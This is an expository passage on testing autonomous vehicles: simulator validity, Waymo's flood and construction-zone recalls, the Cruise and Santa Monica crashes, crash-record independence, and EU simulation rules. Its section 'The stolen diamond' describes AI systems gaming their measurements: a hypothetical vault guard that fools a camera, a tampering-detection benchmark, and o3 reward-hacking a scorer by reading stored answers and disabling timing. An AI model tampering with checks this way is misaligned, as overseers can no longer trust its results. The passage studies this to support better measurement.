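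The mix of crash types can be checked separately. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares its generated crashes with real ones by measures that include the total variation distance,

½ × Σ |share of a type among generated crashes − its share among real crashes|.

The paper reports a close match, but the generator receives the real distribution of crash types as an input, so we should expect some agreement. The measure also does not account for how often crashes happen, so a simulator in which every type of crash is ten times too rare would still have a distance of zero.

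Near-misses provide more data than crashes because they are much more common. A tester can compare how often simulated and real vehicles come within, say, one second of a collision. But it is hard to know how many near-misses correspond to one crash. *Simulating the Unseen* favours learning from near-misses, but warns that measures such as the time to collision are reliable signs of danger only when they are close to zero. Moderately low values are a poor guide to the chance of a crash.

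### How large an error would change the decision?

A developer can also calculate how wrong the traffic model would have to be to change the decision. With importance sampling, this takes no new simulations, because making cut-ins k times as common multiplies their weights by k. In the example above, car A's estimated rate becomes 5 + 10k crashes per million trips. If the limit is 50, the car passes as long as real cut-ins are less than 4.5 times as common as simulated ones. The developer can then check whether the traffic data rule out a larger factor.

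Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated that a newer version of Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles in a simulated copy of the urban track, about 1,000 times the human rate. That margin is so large that the software would still be judged unfit for public roads if errors in the traffic model had inflated the estimate tenfold. If the estimate had been half the human rate, an underestimate of a little more than twofold would have been enough to reverse a verdict that the software crashes less often than human drivers.

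This estimate is also much higher than Feng and colleagues' track tests imply. Even if their runs on the urban track had covered only a tenth of a mile each, the rate would be about 14 crashes per million miles, compared with 3,010 in the later study. The gap doesn't show which estimate is closer to reality, because the software, traffic model and test set-up had all changed, and a crash rate means little without a description of the test that produced it.

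The 2025 tests also revealed that the software could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Its developers then fixed this fault, which could be found without an accurate crash rate. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a test that concentrates on extreme cut-ins will miss many important failures.

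Changing the weights also cannot account for a hazard that the simulation leaves out. If the traffic model contains no flooded roads, its estimate includes no crashes on them, whatever weights are used.

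## Floods and road works: Waymo's simulated hazards and its recalls of 2026

Generative video models can add a flooded road to a simulator even if nobody has recorded one. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced a simulator that does this. About ten weeks later, one of its cars drove into floodwater on a real road, and Waymo recalled its driverless fleet. It issued a second recall in June after its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes.

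### The Waymo World Model

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a version of Genie 3 adapted to driving. Genie 3 is a general world model from Google DeepMind, which, like Waymo, belongs to Alphabet. It generates scenes that respond to a user in real time. These scenes stay consistent for minutes, according to the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, *Genie 3*.

Waymo's model is built on Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it has material on events that Waymo's cars never encountered. Most driving simulators learn only from recordings by the developer's own cars. Further training taught Waymo's model to generate lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images.

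Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- Driving actions set what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have kept going in a situation where it yielded.
- Scene layout sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- Language changes the weather or the time of day, or describes an entirely new scene.

The published examples include a tornado, a fire, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a suburban cul-de-sac where furniture floats in stagnant flood water.

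Waymo says that such simulations create "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but the announcement contains no benchmark results. It doesn't report how often the driving software coped with the generated hazards, or compare any of them with a real one. No independent evaluation accompanied the launch, and none seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026. Waymo may have tested the model thoroughly in private.

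Published evaluations of other driving simulators mostly address different questions. *HelloWorld* (2026) evaluates visual quality, response to controls, agreement between cameras, stability over repeated generation, speed and lidar. Fifteen experts compared videos from *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) with those from four other models in 60 scenarios, and preferred the *WAM-Sim0.1* videos in 72% to 98% of scenarios, depending on the other model. *WM-Cov* (2026) is more relevant to rare hazards. It studies when a set of generated tests is adequate, and distinguishes the scene a tester requested from the scene the simulator produced, but it does not measure how often any deployed world model generates faulty scenes.

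A generated flood could look realistic while the simulator predicts the wrong outcome for a car that enters it, because muddy water can look much the same at 10 centimetres deep as at 50. If no water leaks in, a car that weighs 2,000 kilograms and has a floor area of 8 square metres floats once the water stands 25 centimetres above its floor, because it then displaces its own weight in water. In the paired tests described earlier, video generators also did worst on properties that a viewer can't see, such as mass.

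### A car that saw the water and kept going

Waymo reported the flood defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), dated 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles. It states that a car "may slow but not stop" on a faster road when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

On 20 April, an empty car reached an impassable flood on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected the water and continued at reduced speed. The report gives no outcome, but FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* says a flood swept the car away on 21 April, apparently in the same event.

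Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident and decided on a recall four days later. The interim remedy consisted of stricter weather rules and changes to the cars' maps, while Waymo worked on a final one. The risk from floods is roughly

loss of control per mile = floods met per mile × P(car enters | flood) × P(loss of control | car enters).

The interim remedy is a sensible precaution because it lowers the first factor. But it does not change how the car responds to a flood, so it fails whenever a flood comes without warning.

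On 20 May, streets in Atlanta flooded before the weather service had issued an advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a robotaxi carrying one of the newspaper's videographers got stuck three times. The first time, it drove into a flooded car park while trying to pull over for safety. Later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while cars in the other lane got through. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the flooding also came too quickly for Waymo's own triggers for restricting the service.

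The Atlanta ride may involve a different fault from the one in the recall report. In April the car detected the water and slowed, but a car that enters a flood at normal speed may not have detected it.

### Closed lanes, before and after the repair

The other recall concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July, covers 3,871 vehicles. According to the report, the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both.

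| Incidents in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | In six events, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had made operational changes |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Freeway restrictions, then a recall and new software in June |
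| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | Halt to freeway service and another recall |

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June, and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The recall report lists the software changes but no test of whether they worked.

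The autumn figures come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, and by 30 November its only remedy was to keep its 4,488 cars off freeways. California had already barred them from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state won't lift the ban without evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones.

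The incidents in October and November show that the June software repair was incomplete. It may still have reduced the rate of such errors, but calculating a rate would require the number of closed lanes the cars encountered, which these sources don't give.

### Where the fault could lie

Waymo had simulated a flood by February, but its software mishandled a real one in April. Simulating a hazard is therefore evidence that a car can handle it only if there is also a record of what the driving software did in the simulation and some reason to think the car would do the same on a real road.

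The sequence provides much less evidence about the quality of the Waymo World Model. Waymo describes it as a simulator for developing and testing the driving software. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the car uses it on the road to decide whether to enter a flood. Several explanations fit the April incident.

| Possible explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Waymo had simulated no comparable flood | Search the record of simulated scenes |
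| Simulated cars got through water that would stop a real one | Send an empty car through water of known depth and compare |
| The software underestimated the depth of the real water | Compare its estimate with a depth gauge |
| The software judged the depth correctly but gave too little weight to stopping | Give the planner the true depth and see whether it stops |
| Simulation had exposed the fault, but Waymo had not yet repaired it | Compare the dates of simulated failures and software updates |

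Only the second explanation requires the world model to have made a wrong prediction. The first is plausible even though the announcement shows a flood, because standing water in a cul-de-sac is a different problem from a flood on a 40-mile-per-hour road. The recall report rules out a complete failure to see the water, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is correct.

We also can't tell from the recalls how useful the simulator is overall, because any failures it helped Waymo prevent wouldn't appear in a recall report. But the April flood does contradict the claim, near the end of Waymo's announcement, that simulation ensures the car can deal with rare challenges long before it meets them.

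### Storms removed from the training data

Weather researchers have run a controlled experiment on rare hazards, which the robotaxi incidents can't provide. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) removed the strongest storms from a model's training data and then tested whether the model could forecast such storms. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

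The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this to produce longer forecasts. The researchers trained it on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They removed tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 (sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres per hour) from the training data, either worldwide or in a single ocean basin. They then tested the models on Category 5 storms (at least 252 kilometres per hour) from 2018 to 2023, of which Sun and colleagues count 20.

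| Category 3–5 storms removed from training | Strong storms left in training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | None above Category 2 | Failed |
| North Atlantic only | Those in other basins | Promising in the North Atlantic |
| Western Pacific only | Those in other basins | Promising in the western Pacific |

Two other versions served as comparisons. One kept all the data, and the other had data removed at random, which helps separate the effect of losing strong storms from that of having less data.

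The version trained without strong storms could not extrapolate from weaker ones. According to envfluids, the research group's website, the model cannot forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. This error is dangerous because people who expect a Category 2 storm may not evacuate.

All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem. A storm 500 kilometres across covers about 0.04% of the Earth's surface. Tripling the error there alone would raise the global average error by less than 0.1%.

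More encouragingly, a model that had learned from strong Pacific storms could apply some of what it learned to Atlantic ones, although its inputs differ between regions. By analogy, a driving model might learn about floods in Atlanta from floods in San Antonio, but not about deep water from shallow puddles. Nobody has tested this on Waymo's model, and storms and flooded roads have little physics in common, so the cyclone result is a reason to run the test but doesn't predict its outcome.

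FourCastNet is also no longer a leading model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer ones, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of the models are in operational use, and their advantage over a leading physics-based forecast was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This counts against any general claim that AI models fail on extreme weather. But the training data still included strong storms, so the result doesn't show whether the newer models can extrapolate.

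A storm can also be rare in ways other than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A tester who held out only the strongest storms would have missed this weakness.

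Weather models can generate extreme storms too. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would turn it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found changes that produced a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such a storm, but it is still only a model's prediction, and the optimiser that chose the starting conditions could have exploited an error in the model. A separate model, preferably physics-based, should reproduce the storm before anyone relies on its details.

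### Designing a rare-hazard test

A sound test has to keep the hazard out of training. The tester must also define the hazard, because in the cyclone experiment, leaving out a region and leaving out a level of severity gave opposite results. For floods, a developer could test severity by training on water up to 10 centimetres deep and testing at 40, or test place by training on one city and testing in another.

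Withholding a hazard from training is difficult with a model built on Genie 3, whose training videos may include thousands of floods. Sun and colleagues retrained FourCastNet without strong storms, but retraining Genie 3 would probably cost far more. A cheaper option is to freeze the model and then build a new physical hazard, such as a flooded stretch of test track. The model cannot have trained on that scene, but it may have trained on similar hazards, so success would be weaker evidence of extrapolation.

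Once engineers have adjusted the software to the closed ramps in Phoenix, they can no longer use those ramps to test whether it recognises closed lanes in general. The May incidents, in which cars drove between cones, would have been a fairer test.

Next, the tester needs physical reference trials. For a flood, this means a basin with a depth gauge, an empty car and an external camera. Some trials should force the car into the water even if its software would have stopped it, for the same reason that the braking example needed a trial without braking. The tester might find that the car loses its grip at 25 centimetres when the simulator predicted 40. Depths that would wreck the car may require a towed shell or a scale model, which adds some uncertainty.

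Before each trial, the tester should record the simulator's prediction and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise the tester can too easily find a simulation that matches the result afterwards. Suppose an engineer generates 20 versions of a flood from slightly different descriptions, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing with the real trial by luck. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The prediction should cover both the car's decision and what the water does to the car, because a simulator can be right about one and wrong about the other.

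Finally, the test needs ordinary scenes as controls, since a car that stops for everything would pass a test that contains only hazards. Waymo's cars have already had this problem. In early May, according to FOX 7 Austin, a robotaxi blocked traffic in Austin because of water that human drivers in the next lane drove through without trouble. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that on 18 November robotaxis that could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco caused traffic jams, and that Waymo paused its service there.

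The best control resembles the hazard as closely as possible. A tester could use the same basin with 2 centimetres of water, so that the surface looks the same but the correct action differs. The invented results below are for 60 trials of each kind.

| Driving software | Stops for deep water | Drives through shallow water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 |
| Never stops | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0 |
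| Usually distinguishes the two | 58 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 0.92 |

The score adds the two success rates and subtracts 1, so software that ignores the depth scores zero however often it stops. But the score weights the two errors equally. If a car meets 1,000 harmless patches of water for every impassable flood, the software in the last row, which stops for 5% of the harmless ones, will make about 50 unnecessary stops for each necessary one. The developer has to decide separately whether that is acceptable.

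Stopping can also be dangerous, especially on a freeway. A test of closed lanes should therefore independently vary whether the lane is closed and whether another hazard gives the car a reason to enter it. If the car enters the closed lane only when the other hazard is present, its priorities are probably at fault. If it enters either way, it has probably failed to recognise the closure. An open lane with cones beside it serves as the control, because the car should be able to use it with or without the other hazard.

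## Robotaxi crashes: who measures what happened

Much of the evidence about Waymo incidents involving floods and closed lanes comes from Waymo's own reports. There was little reason to doubt those reports, because they counted against the company. Who keeps the records matters more when a company uses them to argue that its cars are safe. The records of two crashes, one involving a Cruise robotaxi and one a Waymo, show how hard it is to measure an outcome independently of the system under test.

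### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Cruise hired the consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. It published both firms' findings in January 2024.

Before the first collision, the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It slowed slightly just before it reached her and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, Smart Cities Dive reports. Its software was then wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

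The software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to a light sideswipe, because a car stopped in traffic is also a hazard. Here the policy responded to a situation that didn't exist. A log built only from the software's classifications would record a side impact and a pullover, but not the person under the car.

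Video from the car showed the dragging, but that didn't ensure that regulators learned of it. Cruise played the video, or tried to, in several meetings with officials. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging and that Cruise's staff didn't point it out. The firm found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise says the department's reasons included the failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

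Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a written report it sent to the federal regulator, NHTSA, within 30 days. He also points out that Cruise and General Motors were both clients of Quinn Emanuel, whose report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Outside experts had to work from the same documents. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes most of his references from the two commissioned reports, and the published technical report has redactions.

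### Three kinds of dependence

A record of an outcome can depend on the tested system's sensors, the system's classifications or the company's choice of what to report. Each dependence needs a different remedy.

| Dependence | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sensors | The record contains the same measurement error as the controller | A glucose sensor that both guides the pump and scores it | A separate instrument, such as a blood test |
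| Shared classification | The measurements are adequate, but the record adopts the system's interpretation | Cruise's "side impact" | Someone else interprets the raw data |
| Selective reporting | A correct record exists, but the people who need it don't receive it | The meetings about the Cruise crash | Automatic disclosure, or a record the company doesn't hold |

An accurate crash report requires both sensors that capture the event and full disclosure of what they recorded. Cruise's problem was its disclosure, which a second camera on the car would not have corrected.

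In Austin, the first record of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses came from outside the company. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that by January 2026 the school district had used bus cameras to document 23 cases. Some happened after Waymo had recalled its software to fix the problem.

In one of the cases, on 12 January, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) attributes this account to federal investigators, who also found that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A record based on the assistant's answer would contain no violation. Asking a person was a sensible precaution,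 but the answer is not an independent record of the outcome if the car acts on it.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it.

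### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but doesn't regulate carmakers, has video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

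Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour when it hit the girl, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph before braking | Measurement | Waymo and NTSB |
| Under 6 mph at impact | Measurement | Waymo; absent from NTSB's preliminary account |
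| 14 mph for an attentive human | Output of a model | Waymo |

If the school's camera recorded the impact clearly, its footage could provide an independent check of the second figure. At 30 frames per second, a car moves about 25 centimetres per frame at 17 miles per hour and about 9 centimetres at 6 miles per hour. An investigator could measure that difference against marks on the road.

No camera can check the third figure, because no human was driving. A rough calculation shows what it depends on. For constant braking,

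impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance.

Suppose the car and the human driver both approach at 17 miles per hour and brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing to 6 miles per hour takes 3.2 metres, and slowing to 14 takes 1.2 metres. The human driver therefore starts braking 2 metres later, or about a quarter of a second.

| Human starts braking later than the car by | Impact speed |
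|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 6 mph |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 mph |
| 0.2 seconds | 13 mph |
| 0.3 seconds | 15 mph |
| 0.4 seconds | 17 mph |

Waymo's claim is plausible, since software can react faster than a person. But attentive people's reaction times differ by more than a few tenths of a second, so a range of impact speeds would be more informative than the single figure of 14.

The approach speed matters at least as much. A car braking equally hard from the same point, but from 15 miles per hour, would have stopped before reaching the girl, because 17² − 6² = 253 is more than 15² = 225. The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might or might not have kept to that speed. If Waymo modeled a human who also approached at 17 miles per hour, its comparison accounts for reactions but not for the possibility that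 a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

A proper test of the claim would start with Waymo publishing the model's inputs for this crash. Researchers could then have attentive people drive past a parked SUV on a closed track, with a dummy that emerges at an unexpected moment, and compare their impact speeds with the model's predictions. They should also record how fast people choose to approach when children are nearby. Because participants in a track test know that something will happen, the researchers should also test the model on real human crashes that its developers didn't use to build it. Waymo calls the model "peer-reviewed", which is a point in its favour, but peer review of a method doesn't verify its output for a particular street.

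On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was careful enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency later asked Waymo for every simulation and analysis related to the crash. The public text of Waymo's reply includes the agency's questions but not Waymo's answers. NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and neither agency seems to have published a conclusion by the end of November 2026.

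### What each record misses

The records differ even on the girl's injuries. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said that first responders had examined her and reported no injuries, while Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor ones. The company's report was more complete here, so an outside record isn't necessarily better.

| Record | Who controls it | What it misses |
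|---|---|---|
| Mandatory crash report | The robotaxi company, under federal rules | Near-misses and violations without a crash |
| Police report | The police | Crashes that nobody reports to them |
| Liability insurance claim | The claimant and the insurer | Injuries for which nobody claims, and most crashes that were someone else's fault |
| Medical record | Hospitals and doctors | Untreated injuries, and often which vehicle was involved |

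Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, including very minor ones. Waymo's cars were involved in 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This count includes any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo analyses, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Waymo estimates these changes from its own cars' sensors, so the percentage is not an independent measure of severity.

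The company also writes the description of the crash. In a report from October 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a truck's trailer hits a stationary Waymo in Atlanta and the passenger goes to hospital with "alleged minor injuries". The public copy hides the exact date and street names, making it hard for outsiders to find the matching police or hospital record.

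Combining police and insurance records helps if they miss crashes for different reasons. If police miss 30% of injury crashes and insurers independently miss 40%, only 12% are missing from both. But police and insurers often miss the same crashes, because people who settle a minor crash privately tend not to report it to either.

### Waymo's crash rates and the human baseline

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. The company compares their crashes per mile with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures cover surface streets but not freeways, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

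| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, based on about three crashes compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

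Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between areas, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Atlanta has Waymo's second-highest injury rate but also its second-largest reduction relative to the benchmark. The percentage reductions therefore depend heavily on how well the company has estimated the injury rate for human drivers.

The benchmark starts from police reports and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It then allows for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police. Waymo acknowledges that this correction is uncertain because reporting may differ from city to city. But removing it would lower the benchmark to about 2.56 and the reduction only to 74%. With the correction, Waymo's rate would equal the benchmark only if the company had reported fewer than one in five of its injury crashes, which would be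 a very large violation of federal rules.

A robotaxi without passengers also has nobody inside who could be injured. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. If half of all its miles were empty and no empty car was ever in an injury crash, the rate for occupied cars would be 1.34, still 64% below the benchmark. The true effect of empty miles on the rate must be smaller, because empty cars can hit people, as one did in Santa Monica. Empty seats also explain little of Waymo's 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

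Other objections are harder to quantify. Some critics cited by Infobae say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison doesn't account for time of day and that it hardly snows where Waymo operates. Koopman argues that aggregate figures can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual failures. He has a point, because most illegal passes of stopped school buses injure nobody, so a car can make them regularly and still have a low injury rate.

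Insurance claims partly address the criticism about old cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024) compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those expected from human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with about 78 expected, and two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26. These reductions of 88% and 92% were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was limited to recent car models. Waymo doesn't decide whether an injured person files a claim, so this evidence is less exposed to selective reporting. However, Waymo employees co-wrote the study with researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re, and because there were only two injury claims, the 92% reduction could be as low as 72% or as high as 99%.

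The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in July 2026. It covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall, though Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The comparison is good support for Waymo's claim because the researchers chose their own baseline, but it doesn't verify the later 221 million miles. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

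Companies also choose which results to display. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) narrowed the results on its website to serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind. This is reasonable because police records of minor crashes by human drivers are incomplete, and Waymo still offers its rates for minor crashes as a download. A regulator could remove doubts about such choices by setting the headline measures in advance.

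### The stolen diamond

The records discussed so far were wrong or incomplete by accident. A different problem arises when the controller's actions can change the readings and an optimiser chooses actions based on the readings it predicts.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a model to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and searches for a sequence after which the predicted video shows the diamond in place. One such sequence keeps the diamond safe, but another lets a thief take it and puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The two videos look the same, so a person who sees only the video will approve of either sequence.

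The model's predictions about the picture trick are correct. A real trial would produce exactly the video the model predicted, so the exploitability gap, measured by the camera, would be zero. By contrast, the box jumped into the humanoid robot's hand only in a faulty model, and a real trial exposed the fault.

Adding sensors helps against accidental errors and can make tampering more difficult, but it doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose that guarding the diamond succeeds 90% of the time, and that each of five sensors has a 1% chance of a false alarm. All five then report success in about 86% of cases (0.90 × 0.99⁵). If a plan that replaces all five signals works 95% of the time, the optimiser will choose that plan instead. With one sensor, guarding the diamond passes 89% of the time, so each extra sensor slightly lowers its pass rate. A sensor that the available actions can't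 reach would help, as would an inspection that the optimiser's score doesn't include.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned this problem into a test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A language model learns to predict the measurements. When every measurement is positive, the task is to use the model to tell whether the outcome really occurred or something tampered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

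This kind of tampering has since appeared without anyone building it into a data set. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation, and a scoring program checked its solution for correctness and speed. The solution defeated both checks by looking up the answer the scorer had already computed and disabling a step the scorer needed to measure the time correctly.

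Nothing suggests that Cruise's or Waymo's cars have learned to tamper with their crash records. The risk would arise if a developer trained a policy to minimise the collisions that the car's own software detects, because the policy could score well either by avoiding collisions or by having more of the kind that the software misses. Outside cameras and injury reports would show which had happened, as long as the developer kept them out of the training score.

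### What a true record leaves out

Even complete and correct records would cover only the action taken, as in the example of the driver who always brakes. We would know exactly how fast the Waymo was going when it hit the girl, but not what a human driver would have done, or what the same car would have done at 15 miles per hour.

The same limit applies to Waymo's totals. Its 841 "fewer" injury crashes are the roughly 1,023 predicted by the benchmark minus the 182 that happened. According to Clubic, Waymo infers that at least 841 people escaped injury. But 841 is a net figure, as in the earlier example where a policy reduced collisions but may have injured different people. Waymo may have prevented 841 crashes and caused none, or prevented 1,023 and caused 182 new ones.

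A taxi service could at least measure the average effect by assigning each ride at random to a robotaxi or a human driver and fitting both kinds of car with the same independent cameras. If Waymo's rates are right, five million miles in each group would give about a 90% chance of detecting the difference in injury crashes. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so its half of the experiment would take less than two weeks. The human half would take longer and cost more. A trial of this size would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

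## Rules and proposals for relying on a model's verdict

Crash records accumulate only after a regulator has allowed autonomous cars on the road. Before that, much of the evidence comes from simulation, and the regulator has to decide which simulations are reliable. The European Union has had rules for this since 2022, and the United Nations agreed on its own set of rules in June 2026. Some AI researchers want to go further and prove mathematically that a system is safe, but such a proof also depends on how well a model matches the world.

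### The European Union's test of a simulator

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer obtains EU approval for a fully automated vehicle. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes a long set of rules for judging whether a simulation is credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add automated valet parking, and left the simulation rules unchanged.

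The regulation's assessment of a simulator ends by defining the "envelope in which the virtual tool can be used", which is close to what this field calls adequacy for a stated use. It doesn't declare the simulator good in general. For the assessment, the manufacturer has to document five things.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Scope | State the assumptions and known limits, and list the validation scenarios with the limits of their parameters |
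| Verification | Check the code, estimate numerical errors and find the inputs that affect the results most |
| Validation | Compare the simulation with reality on chosen measures, such as when the car starts to brake |
| Uncertainty | Estimate the uncertainty in the data, parameters and structure, calculate its effect on the results and add safety margins where needed |
| Changes | Store every version used for certification, describe what changed and trace each result to its version |

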